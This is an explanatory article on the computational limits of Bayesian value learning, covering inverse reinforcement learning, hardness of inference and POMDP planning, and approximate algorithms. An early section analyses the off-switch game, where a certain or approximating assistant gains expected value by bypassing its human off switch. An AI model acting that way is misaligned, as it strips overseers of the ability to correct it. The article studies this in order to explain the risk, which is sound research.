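# Can Bayesian value learning be computed? Limits, approximations and learned inference

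## Learning what someone wants by Bayes' rule

In value learning, an AI system works out what a person wants from evidence instead of receiving a fixed objective from its designers. The evidence is mostly behaviour, such as the road someone takes to work or the plan they veto. A Bayesian value learner assigns a probability to each thing the person might want, revises those probabilities whenever the person acts, and uses them to choose its own actions. The reference entry *Value Learning* on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and AI, credits the proposal to Daniel Dewey's 2011 paper "Learning What to Value".

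The worry behind value learning dates back at least to 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that anyone who sets a machine going and cannot interfere with it had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, quote Wiener and add a textbook example in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for each act of cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to repeatedly dump the same dirt and clean it up again. More capable optimisers make this kind of failure worse because, as Hadfield-Menell (2021) points out in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, they are better at exploiting the gap between the objective someone wrote down and the one they meant.

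### Why uncertainty looked like a safety feature

An assistant that knows it may be wrong about the objective has a reason to let people correct it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this with an assistant that is considering an action but does not know how much the action is worth to the human. The assistant can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch.

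Suppose the assistant thinks an action has a 70% chance of being worth +10 and a 30% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 4. Waiting for the human to decide has an expected value of 7 if the human allows only good actions, because blocking a bad action gives 0 instead of −10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that, with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the assistant gives some probability to both the action being good and its being bad.

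An assistant that is certain of the action's worth gains nothing by letting the human decide. If it also thinks the human might err, it gets a higher expected score by bypassing the off switch. Sometimes that is right. The same paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where nobody would want the toddler to be able to switch off the car. But a machine that is certain and mistaken would bypass the switch too. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a compatible result in a different model, where uncertainty is a necessary condition for the machine to leave its off switch alone when the human is only boundedly rational. Uncertainty may not be sufficient, because even an uncertain machine could do better by overriding someone whose judgement is as unreliable as a toddler's.

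### Updating the belief

The usual setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP, a model of sequential choice. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The decision-maker always sees the current state. Solving an MDP means finding the policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, that yields the most reward on average.

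In value learning, the assistant knows everything in the MDP except the reward, which depends on an unknown reward parameter, θ. In a small problem, θ might be a label for one of two goals. In the Minecraft building game in *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), θ is the complete block-by-block design of a house.

The assistant starts with a prior, a probability for each value of θ before any evidence comes in. It also needs a human model: the probability of each human action, given the situation and θ. Bayes' rule combines the two into a posterior, the distribution over θ once the evidence is in:

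P(θ | a₁, …, aₙ) ∝ P(θ) × P(a₁ | s₁, θ) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ, θ)

Here aₜ is what the human did in state sₜ. Ramachandran and Amir gave this calculation its standard form in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the probabilities of moving from one state to another cancel when the posterior is normalised, because they are the same for every θ.

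Most of this literature assumes a Boltzmann-rational human, who chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × value). The human is more likely to choose better actions but sometimes makes mistakes. At β = 0 the human picks at random, and as β grows the human chooses the best action more consistently.

Take a commuter who cares either about scenery or about speed. The assistant gives each goal a probability of 0.5. Every morning the commuter picks one of two roads. The scenic road is worth 1 to a scenery-lover and 0 to someone in a hurry, and the fast road is worth 0 and 1. With β = 1, a scenery-lover takes the scenic road with probability e/(e + 1), about 0.73, and someone in a hurry takes it with probability 0.27. So when the commuter takes the scenic road, the probability of the scenery goal becomes

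(0.5 × 0.73) / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.73.

A second scenic morning raises the belief to 0.88. In terms of odds, each scenic choice multiplies the odds on scenery by e, about 2.7, and each fast choice divides them by e, so one fast morning would bring the belief back to 0.73. The size of these steps depends on the human model. With β = 5, a single scenic morning would have raised the belief from 0.5 to 0.99, and with β = 0, no number of mornings would have changed it.

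Some actions reveal nothing about what a person wants, whatever the value of β. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) describe a person building one of two shapes out of blocks. Both shapes need a first block, and the person does not mind where it goes, so watching them place it does not change the assistant's beliefs about which shape they want.

The arithmetic in the commuter's case is trivial because the example supplies the value of each action. In a real MDP, the value of an action includes everything that follows from it, so the assistant has to work out what a person with goal θ would do at each later step, and repeat this for every θ it is considering. Hadfield-Menell describes this replanning for each candidate as often unacceptably slow. Each candidate goal adds a planning problem, and the Minecraft game has more than 10^400 candidates.

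### Planning with the belief

The assistant must still use its posterior to choose an action. Suppose it must book the commuter a holiday train, either the panoramic line or the express, and each is worth 1 if it suits the commuter's goal and 0 if not. After one scenic morning, the panoramic line has an expected value of 0.73 and the express 0.27. If the assistant will never learn anything more, it only needs to compare these two values. *The Off-Switch Game* states the general result that, in an MDP where no further evidence about the reward can arrive, an agent can replace its distribution over rewards with the average reward and behave identically, so uncertainty about the reward adds no computation to planning.

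It starts to lower the expected value once the assistant can learn. Suppose the assistant can ask the commuter what they want and get an honest answer, but the nuisance of being asked subtracts 0.2. Asking is then worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. After one scenic morning, booking straight away is worth 0.73, so the assistant should ask. After two, booking straight away is worth 0.88, so it should book without asking.

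Now suppose the assistant can postpone the booking without penalty and watch which road the commuter takes. Watching for one more morning doesn't help, because neither outcome would change the booking. If the commuter takes the scenic road again, the assistant books the panoramic line. If the commuter takes the fast road, the belief falls back to 0.5, where the panoramic line is still as good a choice as any. The expected value therefore stays at 0.73. Watching for two more mornings raises it to 0.82, because two fast mornings in a row would tip the belief towards speed and change the booking. An assistant that looks only one morning ahead would wrongly conclude that waiting is pointless.

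A Bayes-optimal plan achieves the highest expected reward under the stated prior, counting the value of future information. *Value learners & wireheading* describes how Dewey's agent finds one by brute force. It looks through every possible future history of its actions and observations, and weighs each by its probability and by the beliefs about the objective that the agent would hold at the end. With two possible observations a day, there are already about a million histories after twenty days.

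A well-known shortcut is for the assistant to forget the history and keep only its belief state, the current probability distribution over everything hidden. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that in their setting the visible state and the belief about θ are together enough for optimal behaviour. In the commuter example, scenic-then-fast and fast-then-scenic lead to the same belief, so the same plan is optimal after either. However, the assistant must now plan over infinitely many probability distributions instead of a finite list of states. A planning problem in which part of the state is hidden is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Value learning is a POMDP if θ is treated as part of the state.

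### What "intractable" means

Complexity theory sorts problems by how fast the work grows with the size of the input. The class P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, which means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. Doubling the input then multiplies the time by a fixed factor, which is 4 for n² and 8 for n³. If an algorithm instead takes 2ⁿ steps, which is exponential time, adding a single item to the input doubles the work.

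NP contains the problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check, even if they are hard to find. For example, a completed sudoku is quick to check. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Planning problems are often in PSPACE, since a program can run through a huge number of possible futures one at a time, reusing the same memory.

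P is contained in NP, which is contained in PSPACE. Nobody has proved that P and PSPACE differ, though nearly everyone in the field expects that they do. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001) point out in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that P ≠ NP would imply P ≠ PSPACE. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in PSPACE, because a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would yield one for every problem in the class. MDPs are in P, while POMDPs over a limited number of steps are PSPACE-complete. For value learning, a problem counts as intractable if, given standard conjectures such as P ≠ NP, no algorithm solves every instance of it in polynomial time.

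The words "every" and "size" in that definition need care. A hardness result rules out a guarantee for every instance, but Lusena and colleagues stress that it does not make all instances hard, and that existing algorithms are both fast and close to optimal on many of them. "Size" means the length of the problem's description, and a short description can stand for a vast number of possibilities. A Minecraft house in the game above is a grid of 1,100 cells with ten block types. That description fits on a page, but an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of possible houses would be too slow to be useful.

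### Limits that faster computers would not remove

Value learning faces other obstacles that people often confuse with the computational one. The first is identifiability, since people with different values can behave in the same way. Someone who loves scenery and someone who hates lorries may both always take the scenic road, and we could not tell them apart however long we watched. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat this ambiguity as fundamental. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard result that, however rich the data, expert behaviour is consistent with a family of rewards that differ by bonuses in some states offset by penalties in others.

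Sample complexity is a problem when enough evidence would settle the question but too little is available. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that for rewards that are weighted sums of known features, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n after n demonstrations. In the simplest setting, no method does appreciably better, so halving the error itself takes about four times as many demonstrations.

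Misspecification means that the model of the human is wrong. For example, the commuter may take the scenic road out of habit rather than preference. An assistant can then apply Bayes' rule correctly and still become confident in the wrong goal. Skalse and Abate (2024) find in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild errors in the model can produce very large errors in the inferred reward.

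### The argument that it cannot scale

The computational limit has a strong reputation. Laidlaw and colleagues write that researchers have largely dismissed assistance games, in which human and assistant share a reward that only the human knows, for complex settings, partly because keeping track of uncertainty over rewards and deciding under it "is considered computationally intractable". Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, a year later, describe the prevailing view in nearly the same terms. Spelled out, the case against exact Bayesian value learning runs like this:

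1. A Bayesian value learner needs the posterior over θ and the plan that is best given that posterior.
2. Computing the posterior is intractable.
3. Computing the plan is intractable.
4. Value learning is not an easy special case of these problems.
5. Approximations lose what made the approach attractive.

So the approach cannot scale.

Premise 1 is true by definition for Dewey's agent. It is less secure if "needs" means that the system must carry out both calculations explicitly, since a system might behave as though it had done them without ever computing a posterior. Premise 2 or premise 3 alone would rule out an exact solution if it held for value learning in particular, which is why the argument needs premise 4. A hard problem can have easy special cases. For example, MDPs are easy even though they are a special case of POMDPs, which are hard. Value learning also has structure that an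 arbitrary POMDP lacks, because the hidden part, θ, never changes and the human has every reason to want the assistant to learn it.

The argument depends most on premise 5, which has the least mathematical support. Nobody runs exact Bayesian inference on problems of any real size, in this field or elsewhere, so an argument confined to exact methods would not concern engineers. The off-switch model does show how an approximation could make an assistant less deferential. If the assistant saves computation by keeping only its single most probable θ, it loses its uncertainty and, with it, its reason to wait for the human. An approximation that kept roughly the right spread of belief might keep most of the deference. Laidlaw and colleagues reject the conclusion outright, citing their Minecraft assistant, which reduced the number of actions that real players needed to finish a house. Their system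 approximates both the belief and the plan, so its success is evidence against premise 5 but does not affect the two hardness claims.

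## The cost of computing beliefs about rewards

Premise 2 is only about how hard it is to compute the belief, a posterior over θ, from a record of someone's behaviour, and not about what the assistant should do with it. Researchers call this task Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward and produces behaviour.

Ramachandran and Amir wrote the posterior in a form equivalent to

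P(θ | a₁, …, aₙ) = (1/Z) × P(θ) × exp(β × [Q*(s₁, a₁; θ) + … + Q*(sₙ, aₙ; θ)])

Here θ is a list of rewards, one for each state. Q*(s, a; θ), the Q-value, is the total discounted reward that someone with reward θ can expect after taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. Z is the normalising constant, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

This formula is flawed because it leaves out a sum that varies with θ. A Boltzmann-rational person picks an action with probability exp(βQ*) divided by the sum of exp(βQ*) over all available actions. Ramachandran and Amir treated that sum as part of the constant, so a θ that makes every action valuable looks well supported by any behaviour. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) keeps the sum.

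### Where the work comes from

Finding Q* means solving the MDP again for each θ, which is quick when the MDP is small. In large environments, a neural network has to learn the Q-values by trial and error. Chan and van der Schaar (2021) point out in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that training such a network easily takes hours and that a sampling method would have to repeat it thousands of times. At three hours each, 5,000 repetitions would take about 20 months.

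The normalising constant adds a second cost, because Z is a sum over every possible θ. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features such as scenery, speed and price, and each weight can take five values. If solving the MDP for one candidate takes a millisecond, the full sum takes:

| Weights | Candidate rewards | Time at 1 ms each |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 625 | 0.6 seconds |
| 10 | about 9.8 million | 2.7 hours |
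| 20 | about 9.5 × 10^13 | 3,000 years |

A large number of candidates does not prove that the problem is hard. If each observation told the assistant about only one weight, and the weights were independent to begin with, the sum over 9.5 × 10^13 candidates would split into 20 separate sums of five terms. But the evidence usually makes the weights depend on each other, so the assistant can no longer treat them separately. For example, a commuter who takes the scenic road may love scenery or hate lorries. If the assistant then learns that they hate lorries, it has less reason to think they love scenery.

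### Sampling instead of summing

Ramachandran and Amir avoid computing Z by using Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through the candidates that visits each one in proportion to its posterior probability. The average of the rewards it visits then approximates the posterior mean. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, works like this:

1. Lay a fine grid over the possible rewards, start at a random point and solve the MDP there to get an optimal policy.
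2. Pick a neighbouring point at random.
3. Calculate the Q-values of the current policy under the new rewards. For a fixed policy these are linear in the rewards, so this step needs no search over policies.
4. If another action now beats the policy's choice in any state, find the new optimal policy, starting the search from the old one.
5. Divide the posterior probability of the new point by that of the old one. If the ratio is at least 1, move. Otherwise, move with probability equal to the ratio.
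6. Go back to step 2.

Z cancels in the ratio in step 5, so the algorithm never has to compute it. The algorithm still has to plan, but a small change in the rewards usually changes the optimal policy only slightly, and a few rounds of improvement are enough to update it.

Ramachandran and Amir tested the method on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states, using simulated agents that acted well but not optimally. The method recovered both rewards and policies more accurately than an earlier non-Bayesian algorithm by Ng and Russell. In an MDP with 16 states, the samples closely matched the true distribution.

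They also proved that, with a uniform prior and rewards no larger than roughly 1/N, the walk needs only about N² steps for N states. Those assumptions limit how far the theorem counts against premise 2. They say that the limit on rewards is not really a restriction, since one can scale the rewards back up afterwards without changing the optimal policy. But shrinking the rewards while β stays fixed changes the human model by making the person almost indifferent between actions, so their behaviour reveals very little about the rewards.

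In the proof, the bound on the number of steps contains a factor e^(2b), where b = 2βN × R_max/(1 − γ), N is the number of observed actions, R_max is the largest possible reward and γ is the discount factor. If R_max is proportional to 1/N, b stays constant as N grows, but then all N observations together can shift the odds between two rewards by at most a constant factor. With β = 1, γ = 0.9, N = 100 and R_max = 1, b is 2,000 and the bound is too large to be useful. The walk might still converge quickly, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

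Topper and colleagues found that quite similar rewards could have extremely different likelihoods when they set β to 50 and used up to 1,000 episodes of behaviour. These differences trap a search at a local peak. To let the search move, they raised the likelihood ratio to the power 1/T, with T starting at 100,000 or more.

### Hardness of Bayesian inference in general

The main hardness results concern Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a set of variables linked by arrows. Each variable has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables pointing to it. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that computing probabilities exactly in such networks is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that a network can encode any logical formula, so an algorithm for inference could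 also determine whether some assignment of true and false to the formula's variables makes it true.

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating the probability of a hypothesis given some evidence, to within any fixed error smaller than 0.5, is also NP-hard. Always answering 0.5 guarantees an error of at most 0.5, and unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a smaller fixed error on every network. Kwisthout notes in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* that the proof needs only one piece of evidence and at most three arrows into each variable. Under standard conjectures, the result also applies to randomised algorithms.

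Approximation is this hard because the algorithm has to condition on evidence. Without evidence, it can simulate the network many times and count how often the hypothesis is true. When there is evidence, it can do the same but count only the simulations that match what it observed, so it needs more simulations the less probable the evidence is. If a person makes 20 choices, each among four equally likely actions, about one simulation in 10^12 will match all of them.

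Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, trace the hardness to networks with conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to 0, and give an efficient randomised algorithm for networks without such probabilities. The relevant quantity is how much a variable's probabilities can change when the variables pointing to it change. For the commuter, this is the ratio of the probability of taking the scenic road given a love of scenery to its probability given a need for speed. The ratio is 2.7 at β = 1 and 148 at β = 5, so the algorithm works better when the human's choices are noisier.

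The guarantee also requires the number of evidence variables to be small. Kwisthout reports that without this limit the problem is NP-hard even when the ratio is close to 1. In value learning, every observed action is a piece of evidence, and weak evidence adds up. For example, twenty scenic mornings at β = 1 multiply the odds on scenery by about 500 million.

### Inferring goals

Those theorems cover networks in general, and inferring what someone wants could be an easier special case. Cognitive scientists have studied this question because people seem to infer goals effortlessly. In Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), the model observer assumes that other people plan approximately rationally and uses Bayes' rule to infer their goals from their actions. This is nearly the same calculation as Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, but over a short list of goals instead of a space of rewards.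 In the experiments, people watched a figure move through a maze and judged which of three places it was heading for.

In *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable*, Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues analysed the complexity of finding the most probable goals in this model. They showed that the problem is tractable in three versions: a single fixed goal, a goal that changes over time, and a series of subgoals that serve one larger goal. In each version, the network's treewidth, a measure of how far its connections are from forming a tree, is at most 6 however long the observer watches. Known algorithms run in polynomial time when treewidth is bounded.

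People often have several goals at once. Blokpoel's (2010) thesis describes a mother who watches her son reject a sour apple and eat a candy bar. She concludes that he is hungry and also wants something sweet. Blokpoel and colleagues proved that inferring several simultaneous goals is NP-hard. Their proof starts from a logical formula made of clauses, each of which is true if at least one of its conditions holds. Each true-or-false variable becomes a goal the person may or may not have, and each clause becomes an action the person takes exactly when the clause is true. An observer who sees all the actions and names a set of goals that explains them has found values for the variables that make every clause true.

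*Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable* (Zeppi and Blokpoel, 2017) summarises the known results on which restrictions make the problem tractable. Inference is tractable if each goal has few possible values and either the person has few simultaneous goals or the best explanation is highly probable. Limiting how many actions the observer sees, or how many the person can choose from, is not enough, even when combined with a limit on either the number of goals or the number of values per goal.

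A reward with 20 unknown weights resembles a person with 20 simultaneous goals, so these results suggest that value learning may be hard when the reward has many unknown weights. But the hard cases in the proof can use any rule for how goals lead to actions, including rules that make an action certain. A Boltzmann-rational person who maximises a weighted sum follows a much more specific rule, and the proof does not show that this case is hard.

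Blokpoel and colleagues' positive result also assumes that the probability of each action given each goal is part of the input, so it leaves out the work of planning. This matters little for a short list of goals in an MDP whose states we can list, since solving one MDP per goal takes polynomial time. But if a short description defines a vast number of states, the planning alone may be intractable.

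### Whether approximation helps

Approximate Bayesian inference can be NP-hard, just as exact inference can. The usual answer to hardness results, that nobody needs the exact posterior, is therefore mathematically unfounded according to Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011) in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*. Their example is finding the most probable explanation of some evidence. This is NP-hard, and so is finding an explanation that is nearly as probable as the best. It is also NP-hard to find one whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold, whatever the threshold between 0 and 1.

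Approximate algorithms often run fast and work well, but according to Kwisthout and colleagues, they do so only on inputs whose structure makes the problem tractable. Anyone who claims that a Bayesian model scales should therefore say which restriction makes it tractable and prove that it does.

Kwisthout and van Rooij, two of the three authors, later qualified this in *Bridging the gap between theory and practice of approximate Bayesian inference*. They argue that approximation can be necessary but is not sufficient by itself. They consider an algorithm that fills in unobserved details at random, finds the best explanation for each version and takes a majority vote. The algorithm needs few samples if the unobserved details rarely change the best explanation, and each sample takes little computation if the network has low treewidth and few values per variable.

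They also separate three meanings of "approximate": an answer can be almost as probable as the best one, resemble the best one, or have a high chance of being the best one. If an assistant gives scenery a probability of 0.51 and speed 0.49, "speed" is an excellent approximation in the first sense, but an assistant that relies on it could choose the wrong train.

In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), participants watched someone stack lettered blocks and guessed the word they were spelling. A model that uses the visible letters to suggest candidate words, and then evaluates only a sample of them, was about as accurate as exact inference over hundreds of words but used much less computation. It also predicted human guesses better, including the errors people make when the first letters are misleading. This fits the argument of Kwisthout and colleagues rather well, because the shortcut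 relies on letters usually being good clues to words and fails when they are not.

In *Approximating Bayes*, Levy (2025) raises a more basic objection by asking what it means for a mind to approximate one computation by carrying out another, and finds problems with three possible answers. Engineers are better placed than psychologists here because they can compare an algorithm's output with the exact posterior on small problems, as Ramachandran and Amir did. But this comparison cannot show that the approximation stays good on problems too large to check.

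The hardness theorems therefore show that approximation does not make Bayesian inference tractable in general. They do not establish whether the inputs that real assistants face are among the hard ones.

### Avoiding the inner planning problem

Much of the progress since PolicyWalk has come from removing the planning inside the loop. Chan and van der Schaar's method, AVRIL, uses variational inference, which chooses a simple family of distributions and finds the member closest to the posterior. One neural network outputs a mean and a variance for the reward, and another outputs Q-values. The networks are trained together to make the Q-values predict what the person did, keep the reward distribution close to the prior, and make the rewards implied by the Q-values probable under the reward distribution.

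Because both networks train at once, AVRIL never solves an MDP to completion. Chan and van der Schaar estimate that this makes it faster than sampling by a factor roughly equal to the number of samples needed. On medical records and simulated control tasks, its policies performed competitively with specialised methods for imitating behaviour from recorded data.

The tradeoff is a cruder posterior. AVRIL learns a single set of Q-values for the whole distribution of rewards, although each reward function has its own Q-values, and Chan and van der Schaar themselves call the idea "theoretically suspect". Their implementation also uses a bell curve for the reward distribution at each point, but Ramachandran and Amir observed that reward posteriors typically have several peaks. If the evidence shows that an outcome is worth either +1 or −1, a bell curve must either concentrate on one of them or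 spread over values that the evidence rules out.

ValueWalk, from Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, returns to sampling but walks through Q-values instead of rewards. Getting from rewards to Q-values requires planning, whereas getting back takes one line of arithmetic:

reward = Q-value of this action − γ × expected Q-value of the next action

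If an action has a Q-value of 10, the best action in the next state has a Q-value of 8 and γ = 0.9, the reward must be 10 − 0.9 × 8 = 2.8. ValueWalk proposes a set of Q-values, computes the rewards they imply, and checks the rewards against the prior and the Q-values against the person's behaviour. The calculation is also smooth enough for the sampler to use the slope of the posterior to take long steps that still reach plausible values.

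Bajgar and colleagues found that ValueWalk scales better than PolicyWalk on problems with finitely many states. On problems with continuous states, it captured the posterior better than AVRIL and imitated the demonstrator more successfully, but it also needs approximations there. For example, when it has only recorded behaviour, it treats the recorded next state as the only possible one. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines working with Q-values and fitting an approximate distribution.

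Bayesian REX uses a different kind of evidence, a person's rankings of recorded trajectories. It assumes that the person is more likely to prefer a trajectory with a higher total reward. To compare two trajectories under a candidate θ, it adds up the rewards along each of them, without working out what an optimal agent would have done. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the feature totals for each trajectory are the same for every candidate, so testing a new one takes only a few multiplications. Chan and van der Schaar point out that the method depends on having somebody to provide the rankings.

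Another way to reduce computation is to search for a single good reward instead of computing a distribution over rewards. Topper and colleagues infer rewards that depend on history, such as a reward for bringing coffee to an office, which requires picking up the coffee first. Even their small grid worlds have millions of candidate rewards, and an earlier method that compares all pairs of candidates would have needed weeks or months. Their search examined between 1,000 and 10,000 candidates per run, and the resulting policies matched or beat the noisy demonstrator, scoring 0.68 against 0.55 in one task and 2.0 against 1.37 in another. However, the search returns only the best candidate it finds, with no measure of uncertainty.

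### When exact updating is cheap

If the assistant can list the candidate rewards and solve the MDP for each, exact updating is easy. With 625 candidates, it solves 625 planning problems in advance and stores the action probabilities. Each observed action then requires 625 multiplications and a division by the total. The amount of computation per action stays constant because θ never changes and the posterior after one action serves as the prior for the next.

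Long lists are manageable if the parts of θ are independent. If the blocks in the Minecraft house were independent, and each action revealed something about only one block, the assistant could store 1,100 × 10 = 11,000 probabilities instead of one for each complete house. Real houses have walls and roofs, so each block gives strong evidence about its neighbours. Exact inference is manageable when dependencies run along a chain, but it gets harder as a three-dimensional grid grows, because the grid's treewidth grows too.

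Updating also takes little computation for some evidence that involves no planning. Suppose a person rates outcomes, each rating is a weighted sum of 20 known features plus Gaussian noise, and the prior over the weights is Gaussian. The posterior is then exactly Gaussian, and the assistant can store it as 20 means and a 20 × 20 table of variances and covariances. If the person instead makes Boltzmann-rational choices between outcomes with known features, the posterior has no such simple formula. But with a uniform prior over a bounded range of weights, its logarithm is concave, so it has no separate peaks where a random walk could get stuck. The mathematical result behind Ramachandran and Amir's theorem then guarantees efficient sampling without requiring the evidence to be weak. This guarantee does not extend to sequential behaviour, because different rewards can have different optimal policies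 and the posterior may then have several peaks.

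## The cost of planning under uncertainty

According to premise 3, even if the assistant were given its posterior without having to compute it, it still could not find the best plan in a reasonable time. Theorems about POMDPs, the class of planning problems that value learning belongs to, support this premise.

### The planning problem

A POMDP consists of:

- a set of states S, a set of actions A and a set of observations Z
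- T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- O(z | s′, a), the probability of then observing z
- R(s, a), the reward for action a in state s
- an initial belief, and either a horizon H (the number of steps) or a discount factor γ

The planner is given all of this but not the state. In value learning, each state is a visible situation paired with a value of θ, and each observation consists of the new situation and the human's latest action. The assistant does not observe its rewards, which would reveal θ.

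After action a and observation z, the belief b changes to b′:

b′(s′) = O(z | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(z | b, a)

The sum predicts the new state, O weights each possibility by how likely it makes the observation, and the division normalises the result. Because θ never changes, the formula reduces to the ordinary use of Bayes' rule when θ is the only hidden part.

The best achievable value from each belief satisfies the Bellman equation, given here in essentially the form used by Hauskrecht (2000), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*:

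V(b) = maxₐ { Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σ_z P(z | b, a) V(b′) }

The first sum is the expected immediate reward, and the second is the average value of the beliefs the planner might hold next. Information has value here even without a curiosity bonus, because a better-informed belief leads to better choices later.

In the train-booking example, let p be the probability that the commuter loves scenery. Booking the panoramic line is worth p, booking the express is worth 1 − p, and asking first is worth 0.8 whatever p is. So V(p) is the largest of p, 1 − p and 0.8, and asking is best when p is between 0.2 and 0.8. On a graph, each plan is a straight line, and V is the height of the highest line at each p. Hauskrecht credits Edward Sondik with showing that, for every finite horizon, a finite list of plans is enough to include a best plan for every possible belief.

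### How fast the list grows

A plan for t steps consists of a first action and, for each observation that might follow, a plan for the remaining t − 1 steps. The number of plans is therefore

N(t) = |A| × N(t−1)^|Z|, with N(0) = 1.

With two actions and two observations, this gives:

| Horizon | Plans |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 128 |
| 4 | 32,768 |
| 5 | about 2.1 billion |
| 10 | about 10^308 |

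Most of these plans are useless because, whatever the belief, some other plan does at least as well. Algorithms can discard them during the computation, which helps a lot in practice, but Hauskrecht notes that identifying all the useful plans is intractable.

An assistant that needs a plan for only one starting belief doesn't have to list every possible plan. It can search forward, trying each action, considering each observation and updating the belief. With four branches per step, ten steps involve about a million sequences instead of 10^308 plans. The work still grows exponentially, and twenty steps involve about a trillion sequences. These counts don't show whether a cleverer algorithm could avoid this growth.

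### Why exact planning is hard

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that finite-horizon planning in POMDPs is PSPACE-complete. The problem is to decide whether some policy, which may use the entire history, reaches a given expected reward. The theorem assumes that the input lists every state and probability in a table, and that the horizon is at most polynomial in the number of states.

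Forward search, exploring one sequence at a time, puts the problem in PSPACE. To show that the problem is among the hardest in PSPACE, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis started from quantified Boolean formulas. An example is the claim that there is a value of x such that, for every value of y, there is a value of z that makes all three of these clauses true:

(x or y), (y or z), (not y or not z)

We can read this as a game in which the planner sets x, an opponent sets y, and the planner sets z. The planner can always win by making x true and then setting z to the opposite of y, so the claim is true. Deciding whether the planner can win such a game whatever the opponent does is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

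The POMDP version replaces the opponent with coin tosses. At the start, it picks one clause at random and hides the choice from the planner. The planner sets x, observes the coin toss that sets y, and then sets z. It receives a reward of 1 if the hidden clause is true and 0 otherwise. Since any clause might be the hidden one, the planner can guarantee the reward only by making every clause true however the coin lands. An expected reward of 1 is therefore possible exactly when the formula is true.

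Hiding the clause keeps the POMDP small, because its states have to track only one clause and whether it is true yet, rather than every combination of values. The hidden clause never changes, like θ, but the planner also cannot see whether the clause is already true. In value learning only θ is hidden, so the theorem alone does not show that value learning is hard.

### Why approximate planning is hard too

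If the planner in the example had to set z before seeing y, it could no longer guarantee a win. Its best expected reward would still be 5/6, because the coin makes one clause false half the time and that clause is the secret one a third of the time. In a larger game with 50 clauses and 20 coin tosses, the best expected reward for a false formula can fall short of 1 by only about one part in 50 million. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, point out that when rewards lie between 0 and 1, the 1987 proof rules out only approximations with exponentially small error. The proof doesn't settle whether getting within 1% of the optimum is easy.

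Lusena and colleagues proved that, for POMDPs with a finite horizon and non-negative rewards, a polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the optimal value to within a fixed relative error ε if and only if P = PSPACE. This holds for every ε below 1. With ε = 0.99, for example, the estimate could be as low as 1% of the true value, and computing it in polynomial time would still require P = PSPACE.

Their proof makes the shortfall large. It uses a theorem by Adi Shamir, which implies that any problem in PSPACE can be turned into a game against coin tosses that the planner can win either almost always or almost never. The POMDP's hidden state stores one variable and its value. If the planner later gives that variable a different value, it loses all further rewards. A planner that changes values will sometimes avoid this penalty, so the POMDP repeats the game until changing values can't gain enough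 reward to hide the difference between the two cases.

The theorem is about estimating the value of the best policy, because the policy may be too long to write down. It has to specify an action for every possible history, and the number of histories grows exponentially. Golowich and colleagues proved that, assuming another standard conjecture, some POMDPs have no near-optimal policy with a reasonably short description of any kind. A small neural network used as a learned planner therefore could not represent a near-optimal policy for those POMDPs, however long we trained it.

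Restricting the planner to simpler policies does not help much. A stationary policy chooses each action from the latest observation alone. Lusena and colleagues showed that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably find a stationary policy that is close to the best one, or even one that is at least as good as the average stationary policy.

### Which results depend on conjectures

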